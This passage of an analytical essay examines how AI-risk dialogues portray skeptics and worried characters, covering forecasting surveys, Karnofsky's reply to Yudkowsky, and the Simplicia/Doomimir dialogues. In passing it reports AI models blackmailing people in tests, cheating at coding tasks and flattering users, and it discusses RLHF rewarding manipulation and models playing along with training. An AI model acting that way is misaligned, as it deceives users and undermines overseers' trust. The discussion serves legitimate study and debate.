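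The society's later essays on MacLeod's novels mostly praise other things too. *Ideological factions amid high-tech surveillance*, by the society's founder, Grossberg, does mention the "highly self-aware libertarians and socialists" of *The Star Fraction*. But his *Identity, anarchy, robots with rights and space colonization* focuses more on the ideas and settings of *The Stone Canal*, including its ambiguous picture of a capitalist society without a state.

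MacLeod was also less of an outsider than Stoddard suggested by calling him an avowed Trotskyite, or revolutionary socialist. He was an active Trotskyist in the 1970s and early 1980s, then joined the Communist Party, which he told The Herald he thought he had left in 1990 or 1991. In a 2000 Reason interview, *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, he described himself as "definitely more libertarian than socialist". By 2007 he was calling himself a hard-left libertarian and had written for the Libertarian Alliance, a British group. He still disagreed with many libertarians, and dismissed as nonsense their claim that capitalism has nothing to do with war, but like Libresco he was writing about a view that already attracted him.

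Stoddard's comment is better evidence than the prizes because he is a libertarian who later became the society's president, and he was talking about how the characters argue. He was also a critical reader who thought that some other novelists had got every version of libertarianism "hopelessly wrong" and that Robert Heinlein had done the same to Marxism in *Starship Troopers*. But he is only one reader, and he knew who had written the books. His endorsement therefore does not count as passing the ideological Turing test, though it shows that a real opponent can accept an invented one.

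Not settling the argument in advance may have helped MacLeod. He told Reason that each novel in his first series undermines the others. The hero of *The Stone Canal* spends his life convinced that his socialist parents were wrong, then returns in *The Cassini Division* to find the solar system socialist. In the next book, the characters see that socialist world as something to fight by any means necessary. A worried author could similarly write a second dialogue in which the skeptic has the stronger argument.

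## What do real skeptics of AI risk argue?

An author who puts the chance of human extinction above 90%, as MIRI's research leadership does, could cast almost anyone as the skeptic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In 2026 the panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. A character who speaks for "skeptics" could therefore represent most of these experts, or a few critics who think the whole subject is a mistake.

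### Seven positions

The linguist Emily Bender doesn't accept that there is one thing called AI to worry about. Her *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the term to a 1950s grant proposal and argues that it has always been a marketing label for unrelated technologies. Using one word for chess programs, protein models and text generators suggests that one technology can do all of this. Someone with her view would object to the first line of most AI dialogues because it treats AI as a single thing.

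Other critics object to the effects of talk about AI danger. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that panic over rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rest on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern and regulation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for claiming that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe from it.

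Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but in the same way as earlier technologies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI as a separate species. They argue that humans became powerful through their tools more than through raw intelligence, so a very capable AI need not be powerful. They also think people can control AI by many ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, as well as by getting its goals right.

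In a 2014 blog post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*, Hanson accepted that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people. But he found it hard to believe that a single project's machine could go from losing to one human to taking over the world within weeks.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think developers can largely predict what training will produce. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a financial interest in the question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object to comparing training to evolution, because evolution could change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They think training is more like raising a child where everyone condemns lending at interest, and that such a child will very probably condemn it too. In *AI Is Easy to Control*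 (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the related argument that developers can inspect and change everything inside an AI, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Kraus, the reviewer, accepts more of the worried argument than any of these people but thinks its central steps remain unproven.

Finally, some skilled forecasters think extinction this century would require too many unlikely events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records the reasons of eleven such skeptics. Most were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or two. The skeptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone and distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments.

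### The reply about good behaviour

Barnett and colleagues offer a reply for the invented skeptic who has no answer when told that a polite chatbot may be acting. They point out that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. They think the same standard should apply to AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to evidence such as AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users excessively. They think this behaviour shows that AI has strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit human-like drives better than alien ones. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain any behaviour after the fact but never say in advance what they expect today's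 systems to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers kept training these systems until they sounded friendly, so a friendly answer is weak evidence of what is going on inside them. In a dialogue that gets this far, the two sides have a real disagreement about which observations count as evidence.

The three also answer the claim that engineers will get only one real try at aligning a dangerous AI. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world either. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where it can resist control in some situations but not others, and engineers can still find and correct faults.

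### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk, not to collect skeptical arguments. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a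 video call with someone from the other group. Both tried to summarise the other's view, then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

Hardly anyone was persuaded. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the growing response from governments and the public.

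The strict definition of existential catastrophe required either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy close to nothing, for at least a million years. But the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 32%.

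Both the skeptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. An invented skeptic who insists that machines will never match people would not represent these skeptics. But they expected the consequences to take much longer than the concerned group did. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

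Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to four questions:

- How long will it take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will killing everyone still be difficult for an advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The skeptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by thinking of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

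Several moderate disagreements can produce such a large gap. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen. Someone who gives each step a 25% chance, given the steps before it, gets 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, while someone who gives each step 75% gets 0.75⁵, or about 24%. These results are close to the two groups' starting estimates, though the participants did not calculate them this way. Such a skeptic would have doubts at several points in a dialogue, and answering one of them would not bring her close to the worried character's estimate. One concerned participant argued that survival also requires many things to go right.

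### What would change their minds

Before the project, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The table shows the two groups' median forecasts for some possible events, and what each group thought the risk would be if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
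|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| In two separate incidents, AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
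| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

A demonstration of dangerous abilities would make the skeptics' estimate of the risk ten times higher. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worry but would not change the skeptics' estimate. Each group would also learn more if its own kind of expert changed their minds. An invented skeptic therefore behaves unlike these people if they give in to a clever thought experiment, or if they remain unmoved after seeing an AI copy itself and escape shutdown.

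The skeptics could not expect to change their minds much without contradicting their current estimates. If someone thinks the risk is 0.1%, she can expect at most a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Expecting little change therefore does not make her closed-minded. Still, each median comes from only about eleven people, who spent only ten minutes on some of these forecasts.

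### Could the worried side describe them?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for each side's three best arguments. This is close to the version of the ideological Turing test in which one person restates another's view, and the AI risk skeptics being described were real people.

The researchers sorted the skeptics' own answers under six headings:

1. Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
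2. Killing everyone is hard.
3. Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
4. There is not enough evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people.
5. Humans will probably solve the problems of alignment and control.
6. The year 2100 is too soon.

The concerned group's version of the skeptical case fit under only four headings, which were the number of steps required for a catastrophe, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of evidence, and the ability of humans to control dangerous technology. Doubts about what AIs will want and the argument that 2100 is too soon had no headings of their own, although a few answers touched on them. Authors worried about AI risk may tend to leave out the same two arguments.

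Rosenberg and colleagues thought each side had described the other well. But they did not ask the skeptics to endorse the summaries of their views, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. When asked for the concerned group's best arguments, one skeptic, whom they call Blake, wrote as a member of that group and complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

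The skeptics' summaries also help in judging invented believers in AI doom. Skeptics were much more likely in them than the concerned group was to say that a small chance of disaster is reason enough for caution. The concerned group relied more on the claim that disaster is likely, so an invented believer who argues only from caution is closer to the skeptics' idea of a believer than to a real one.

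### Skeptics change their minds

In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the last eighteen months of progress the most. But superforecasters did about as well overall as experts on 38 short-term questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

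Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. In mid-2025, those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected it to be the "technology of the decade" by 2040, comparable to credit cards. Nine months later, their most common choice was "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports forecasts for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. If such AI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

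Someone who changes her forecast of AI progress may also change her estimate of risk, even if she hears no new argument about alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts experts' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who shares both estimates and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the total risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 60%, the total becomes 6.8%.

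Named skeptics' views can also stop matching their reputations. In November 2026 Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that the two agreed more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040. An author who now had "Erdil" call superhuman AI a fantasy would misrepresent his views.

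In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that his framework still applies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says he doesn't worry much about it. He also says, "We're not AI skeptics." Earlier, after disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them new supporters, he and Kapoor warned on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, against changing one's view of AI's future because of a single product.

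Readers should therefore compare a character with what skeptics were saying when the author wrote the dialogue. It would be unfair to criticise a skeptic written in 2021 for not knowing what chatbots could do in 2026, but a skeptic written in 2026 should not doubt that AI can write working software. Claims about what AI can't do tend to go out of date fastest. Hanson's doubts about one project overtaking everyone else and the forecasters' point about how hard it would be to kill everyone depend less on the latest model.

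### What a recognisable skeptic would say

No character should make all of the following points, because real skeptics disagree with each other. Bender, for instance, would reject the terms Barnett and colleagues use. But an invented skeptic who makes none of these points, or who drops each one after a single reply, is unlikely to represent anyone in this section.

1. "AI" and "superintelligence" are vague words, and the worried character should say which systems she means.
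2. An AI can be very capable without having much power over people.
3. Progress will come through many advances at many organisations, so one system is unlikely to leap far ahead of the rest.
4. Training acts directly on the network that will make the decisions, so evolution is a poor guide to the result.
5. If good behaviour is no evidence that an AI is safe, the worried character should say what would be.
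6. AI will spend years being strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, and people will use that time to correct it.
7. Extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, and killing every last person is very hard.
8. AI may well become dangerous eventually, but probably not this century.
9. Even a 1% risk is serious, and someone can think so without expecting disaster.
10. A real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would change the skeptic's mind much more than another theoretical argument.

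## What happened when the real opponent answered?

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in which he argues with the character OpenPhil. About three weeks later Karnofsky, who then led the real Open Philanthropy, published a reply. Readers can therefore compare the character's lines with the report it defends and with the views of someone who could speak for the foundation.

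Karnofsky was a different sort of skeptic from Hanson or Bender. He took the danger seriously, and his foundation probably supplied most of the money for AI safety work. But he expected advanced AI later than Yudkowsky did and was less sure of disaster, so Yudkowsky's character OpenPhil counts as an invented skeptic compared with its author.

### The forecast

The argument was about a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains, she estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and then how much it would take to train an AI that performs about as much. Nobody knows the second figure, so she tried six "anchors". The lowest was the computation one brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations,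 and the highest was all the computation animals' brains have performed since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹. Three estimates based on training neural networks ran from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶. She then worked out when somebody could afford each amount. Weighting the six by plausibility gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The dialogue gives the median as 2050.

Alexander's rounded figures show how this produces a date. Suppose the training takes 10³³ operations. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so the training would have cost $10¹⁶. If computing prices halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount of computing needed at the same rate, each halves eight times by 2040. The cost then falls by a factor of 2¹⁶, to about $150 billion. On Cotra's assumptions somebody might spend $100 billion on one AI in 2040, so this anchor alone gives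 a date soon after that.

### Did Cotra assume today's methods?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one is no guide to the other. In the dialogue, forecasters have been making this mistake since 1988, each time with a new biological quantity.

His OpenPhil is confident that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method that will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It thinks this is true "in all probability" and at one point calls it "supremely obvious".

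Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answers by quoting Cotra, who thought her median was useful "even if TAI [transformative AI] is produced through a very different path". She reasoned that by the time somebody can afford the expensive method she describes, somebody may well have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one.

Yudkowsky had some basis for the line. Cotra's calculation uses the cost of training with current methods, and Karnofsky thinks that something not too far from the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, is a strong contender. He also finds it odd to be confident that a new approach will have taken over by 2040. So the real opponent leans the same way as the character. But Cotra used current methods to estimate the cost of transformative AI, while the character is nearly certain about what developers will do. Much of the dialogue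 then refutes that certainty.

### What did the 2050 figure mean?

The character does better here. It gives 2050 as the report's median, "with very wide credible intervals around both sides". Later it asks whether the calculation at least provides "a soft upper bound" on the computation needed. The idea is that if the expensive method would work, AI will probably have arrived by the time people can afford it, even if nobody finds a better one.

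Karnofsky values the report mainly for this bound, and he says most of Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to it. He found only one exchange in the dialogue that addresses the idea. In it, "Eliezer" replies that the method might not work at all, since a scaled-up GPT would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks a slightly modified version probably would work. The dialogue spends only a few lines on this real disagreement.

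Still, Cotra had called her figures a "rough central estimate". She thought undiscovered routes to AI made her dates look too late but other distortions made them look too early, and she settled in between. The character follows her wording here, while Karnofsky reads the same numbers differently.

The OpenPhil character misses one of Cotra's caveats. "Eliezer" accuses the foundation of assuming its errors are equally likely in either direction, and OpenPhil doesn't object. But Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI by a date as near as 2025, because data, testing and regulation could cause delays even when the computing was affordable. She expected it to underestimate the chance by a date as distant as 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

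### Moravec and the thirty-year rule

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that AI would match humans around 2010, when supercomputers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character thinks this was foolish because Moravec left out the computation needed for training, and suggests he was "motivatedly credulous" to overlook something so obvious.

Karnofsky says that this was not the foundation's view. In 1990, he and Cotra would have named a later date out of general caution, but he considers Moravec's forecast "impressively good" for its kind. Most people in 1988 thought such AI was nowhere close. If it arrives around 2060, Karnofsky's own median, a guess of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than theirs, and Moravec did better still if it arrives as early as Yudkowsky expects.

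Yudkowsky was probably guessing, since Karnofsky quotes nothing that the foundation had published about Moravec. The guess was wrong, and Yudkowsky could have found that out by asking. It was still reasonable, because Cotra's method includes exactly what Moravec omitted, and people who correct a mistake often think it was a silly one.

He also has the character concede a point that Karnofsky disputes. Platt's law, a half-joking rule from the writer Charles Platt, says that every forecast puts powerful AI thirty years away. In the dialogue, OpenPhil admits that it "unwittingly chose literally exactly the median that Platt predicted". Karnofsky replies that his own median was forty years away, and that several people who used Cotra's analysis arrived at fifteen or less. He also doubts that past forecasts fit the rule very well. A commenter fitted a line to them that put Cotra's date more than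 thirty years out, though the fit to Platt's law improved after the commenter dropped every forecast later than 2100. Karnofsky would have accepted the milder charge that "a few decades" is a suspiciously comfortable answer, but a reader of the dialogue would think the foundation had accepted the stronger one.

Even the character's opening line, about a "Very Serious report" that the foundation's leaders take "Very Seriously", annoyed Karnofsky. He calls it pretty misleading, since the foundation released the report on LessWrong as a draft for comment and left it as Google documents. He has a point about the presentation, but Alexander notes that the report ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

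His general complaint is that the dialogue could easily give readers a wrong impression of both the report and the foundation's opinion of it. He said something similar in 2017 about steelmanned versions of his arguments. About half of his reply is quotations, because he is often surprised by how people he respects mischaracterise the work they criticise. He invites readers to check that he hasn't quoted anything out of context.

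### Yudkowsky's side

Yudkowsky tells readers that some of his speakers are imaginary, though his labels vary. He notes that the real Eliezer was eight years old in 1988 and isn't on record as saying any of this. Moravec is sometimes "Imaginary Moravec" and sometimes just "Moravec". The foundation's speaker is "Imaginary OpenPhil" on one line and "OpenPhil" on all the others. Hardly anyone would mistake the conversation for a transcript, but the labels don't show which of the OpenPhil character's opinions come from Cotra's report and which Yudkowsky made up.

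In one place he admits that he can't write the other side. "Eliezer" doubts that Cotra's assumptions fit the history of AI, OpenPhil insists that they do, and "Eliezer" asks how. Instead of an answer, the dialogue has a note that "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here." This is more honest than inventing a weak answer, and few writers of dialogues do it. But "Eliezer" then says he isn't convinced, even though the dialogue hasn't given OpenPhil's answer.

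The character also wins a point. It notices that "Eliezer" has denied that the forecast gives an upper bound while insisting that its dates are predictably too late, and it tells him to choose between the two claims. He admits that there is "some justice to that" and now says that the calculation reveals very little about when AGI will arrive and that, separately, he thinks the dates are too late.

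Yudkowsky gave the arguments he most disliked to a separate composite character in the same dialogue, Humbali, who keeps asking "Eliezer" what happens if he is wrong and insists that anyone unsure of their forecast should move it towards 2050. Near the end, OpenPhil asks whether "Eliezer" thinks the foundation argues like that. He answers "Good heavens, no!" and adds that it has mostly kept to the substance. Karnofsky noticed the distinction. He suspected that much of the dialogue was a reaction to people like Humbali, and he largely agreed with Yudkowsky about them. He wrote that someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to brains will find no argument in Cotra's report for changing their mind.

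Some readers thought Karnofsky had missed the point. One commenter on his reply took Yudkowsky's real argument to be that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence along different paths, so a forecaster has to show that one path is evidence about the other. Karnofsky answered that evolution was only a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper bound. The commenter may be right about which argument matters most, but that would not show that the foundation held the character's opinions. The forum's curator, who recommended the reply to readers, wrote that a good conversation should allow for a claim, a critique, a critique of the critique, and a critique of that, and that this one had reached the third stage.

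### A request for contradiction

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which summarised what he thought OpenPhil had believed about AI and asked people who had been there to correct him. He had been giving this account in private, and felt guilty that the people he was criticising had not had a chance to answer.

He said that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the foundation and effective altruists in Oxford thought AGI was probably thirty or more years away and put the chance of AI ruin below 10%. He believed these views had controlled the funding. To change his mind, he wanted evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or feared it more, had directed substantial amounts of money or had the foundation's public backing. He said in advance that mere tolerance of dissent would not count.

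Some replies to the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* supported its claims. One researcher, whose group Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that a median of about thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin were fair figures for the organisation in 2020, if one had to give it a single view. But the researcher doubted that those beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research.

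Another commenter went further, writing that most of the foundation's safety funding seemed to have gone to work aimed at earlier or more dangerous AI, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. The commenter pointed to a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI before 2036 at more than 10% and called this an important reason for making it such a high priority. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

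Commenters found a statement about the risk of ruin that Karnofsky had written in August 2022, and the shortened LessWrong version quotes it. He said he had little sympathy for anyone so confident about AI takeover that they put the odds under 10% or over 90%.

The philosopher Toby Ord corrected the claim about Oxford. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected AGI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight were less than twenty years away, and the middle of the group was 2034. Yudkowsky's summary was closer on ruin, since Ord had put existential risk from AI at 10%.

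Barnett, who thinks training is largely predictable, raised a problem that also affects the dialogue. Yudkowsky describes Cotra's forecast as one about AGI, but her definition of transformative AI required software that could speed up the world economy's growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. AGI could plausibly arrive some time before that.

Most of these witnesses had worked at the foundation, taken its money or belonged to the groups under criticism, so they had reason to remember the past favorably. Ord's dates are better evidence than the recollections because he took them from curves people had drawn at the time. In response to the answers about funding, Yudkowsky turned to whether the foundation had done more good than harm by being involved at all, and did not say that the answers had changed his mind. The commenter who had described the foundation's grants asked whether those facts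 had ever been central to his claim. Yudkowsky granted that the staff were "very earnest people trying to figure out what was legit", but still called their estimates absurd.

### Does the character pass?

Whether the portrait was accurate is a separate question from who made the better forecast. Karnofsky has moved towards Yudkowsky on the second question, writing in the LessWrong discussion that he now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031.

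Nobody held a blind vote on the OpenPhil character, so the nearest thing to an ideological Turing test is Karnofsky's reaction, and he did not endorse it. He had an interest in defending his foundation, but the passages he quotes support him on the most important point, that Cotra did not rely on deep learning being the method that succeeds.

Bensinger's version of the test ignores manner, and by that standard the character gets a good deal right, including the method, the wide uncertainty and the allowance for better algorithms. Its clearest errors are its certainty about deep learning, its contempt for Moravec and its concession on Platt's law. All three make the foundation look more arrogant or more careless than it was. Three errors are too few to prove bias, but an author who was only uninformed would probably have made some errors that flattered his opponent.

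The character would fail at once if it had to pass as someone from the foundation. It describes 2007 as "before time actually got started", which nobody there would say except as a joke. It also uses "we" for people who disagreed with one another. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050 and Karnofsky's was about 2060, and some people Karnofsky knew expected much earlier dates.

OpenPhil is a better steelman than Karnofsky's complaints might suggest. Its best argument, which catches "Eliezer" in an inconsistency, is one that Karnofsky does not make in his reply. But OpenPhil has no good answer to the dialogue's main objection. "Eliezer" points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts and that nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and he asks why computation should be a better guide than power.

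Alexander describes the foundation's answer, which drew on a comparison of natural and human-designed systems to see which generally performed better. Partly on that basis, Cotra assumed that an AI would need about ten times as much computation as a brain. If human designs usually come within a modest factor of natural ones, the brain is some guide to what an AI will need. A defender of the report in the 2025 discussion called this the main reply to Yudkowsky, but admitted that the written evidence for it was thin.

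Karnofsky answered the comparison with power consumption more directly. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and were only now approaching the brain's power consumption. He thinks computation shows this kind of pattern. Yudkowsky might have had a good reply, but he didn't have to give one in his dialogue.

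## Do composite and allegorical characters pass?

Nobody can correct a composite character, or a robot from another planet, with the authority Karnofsky had over the OpenPhil character. But readers can still say whether they recognise themselves in such a character, and on LessWrong they often do in the comments.

### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack Davis, who defended steelmanning against Bensinger, also wrote a series of dialogues between the hopeful Simplicia Optimistovna and the gloomy Doomimir Doomovitch. He wrote them to explore his doubts about the standard case for pessimism, so here he disagrees, at least in part, with the worried speaker.

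In the first, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, published in October 2023, Simplicia produces a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down and adjust its goals. Doomimir calls this role-play. He asks her to imagine humans capturing an alien and forcing it to act in a play. The alien could learn an obedient character's lines while planning to rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had goals of its own before anyone taught it the lines. She sees no sign of a similar schemer inside a language model, which is the result of fitting a curve to data.

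Her favourite evidence is a small network that researchers trained to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 such sums, and they trained it on 80% of them. About 59⁷⁰⁰ different sets of answers to the other 700 or so sums would have been consistent with the training data, yet the network got them right. She says that someone reasoning without running the experiment would have put the chance of that at effectively nil.

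Doomimir accepts the result but denies that it applies to messier subjects, such as goodness. Arithmetic has a single correct solution for training to find, and he thinks those subjects do not. Simplicia replies that two programs trained on different texts to represent English words as lists of numbers found nearly the same relationships between the words. Messy subjects may therefore leave less room for strange solutions than Doomimir thinks.

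### An exchange about human feedback

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. The two characters disagree about what the model learns from this.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, from February 2024, Doomimir argues that raters make mistakes, so a system that works out what earns a thumbs-up will outscore one that is simply helpful. The system will need some idea of how a nice person talks, but that idea need not end up controlling it. He compares this to how an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants do not take over the employee's brain. Simplicia objects, "Language models aren't an agent that *has* a model. The model *is* the model." She says he is imagining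 an agent that existed before training and is now trying to get a good score.

She also mentions an experiment in which networks learned to read handwritten digits even though each correct label came with twenty random ones. If the twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit gets three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit gets two, so the right one is still the most common. She asks why biased ratings should lead to extinction rather than slightly worse performance.

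Doomimir misses a good reply, which is that collecting more ratings cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, the falsehood is the most common label, and more ratings only reinforce it. He had mentioned raters' mistakes himself a minute earlier, but instead of making this argument he says that training is "definitely, definitely not going to work" for goodness.

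In *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), the pair return to the subject. Simplicia describes an old thought experiment about an AI with a reward button, in which someone with unlimited computing power searches for the simplest program that gets people to press the button most often. A weak program might behave well, but a strong one would trick people into pressing the button or seize it. She agrees that this would be terrifying, but says real RLHF works differently because it reinforces things the model has already done and often penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour.

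In the usual form of this penalty, developers maximise

average reward − β × D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the original model gives a certain manipulative answer one time in a billion, and raters score it 10 points above an honest one. With β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new model still gives it only about once in 45,000 times. This is the protection Simplicia has in mind. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴⁰, and the new model gives the manipulative answer almost every time. Her argument therefore depends on the value of β, which neither character discusses.

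The penalty also does little to prevent faults that are common in human writing. If the original model flatters people in 10% of its answers, and raters give flattery 3 extra points, then with β = 1 the new model flatters them in 69%. Simplicia has a decent argument that RLHF won't uncover bizarre ways of manipulating people, but not a decent argument that it will make a model honest.

When she says that RLHF seems to be working pretty well, Doomimir answers that of course it does, since developers have optimised the system to seem good to her. She replies that engineers have made progress on a similar problem. Image-recognition systems used to give absurd answers when someone altered a picture in ways people couldn't see, but after further training, the pictures that fool them tend to affect human viewers too. She asks why this isn't progress on alignment.

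Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, or hitting about one possibility in 10³⁰, and that work like this might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suggests that their real disagreement may be about how small the target is, because an AI with roughly the right goals might still preserve much of what people value. She wants to discuss this, but he says he won't waste his time on "the ineducable", and the scene soon ends.

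The dialogue stops just as the two characters find their main disagreement, because the worried one refuses to go on. His refusal makes him look worse than his argument does.

### How Doomimir's side took him

The LessWrong curator who promoted *The Standard Analogy* shared Doomimir's general outlook and found the portrayal "a bit unfair" to people who hold it. But the curator also thought the portrayal was helpful for understanding how the arguments come across, and praised the dialogues as the kind that justify the genre.

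The unfairness may lie mostly in Doomimir's manner. He guffaws, calls a well-known computer scientist an "autogenocidal maniac" and addresses Simplicia as an Earthling. One reader complained that he laughs and gets enraged when he should point out how much more dangerous reinforcement learning becomes once an AI understands its own situation. That is true of the third dialogue, but in the second he does warn that training could favour systems that model the training process and play along with it.

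John Wentworth, who works on alignment, played Doomimir in a performance at the LessOnline festival, though performing a part isn't the same as endorsing it. A later reviewer of *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* noted that Wentworth had continued Doomimir's argument in the comments, which is better evidence. The reviewer thought this doesn't happen with straw men, and it suggests that a real person worried about AI risk found the character's case worth continuing. The reviewer also identified Doomimir with Yudkowsky and credited Davis with basing the character on the exact words and analogies that Yudkowsky and others use.

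This is fairly good evidence that Doomimir is recognisable, at least if readers ignore his manners, as they would under Bensinger's version of the ideological Turing test.

### Who is Simplicia?

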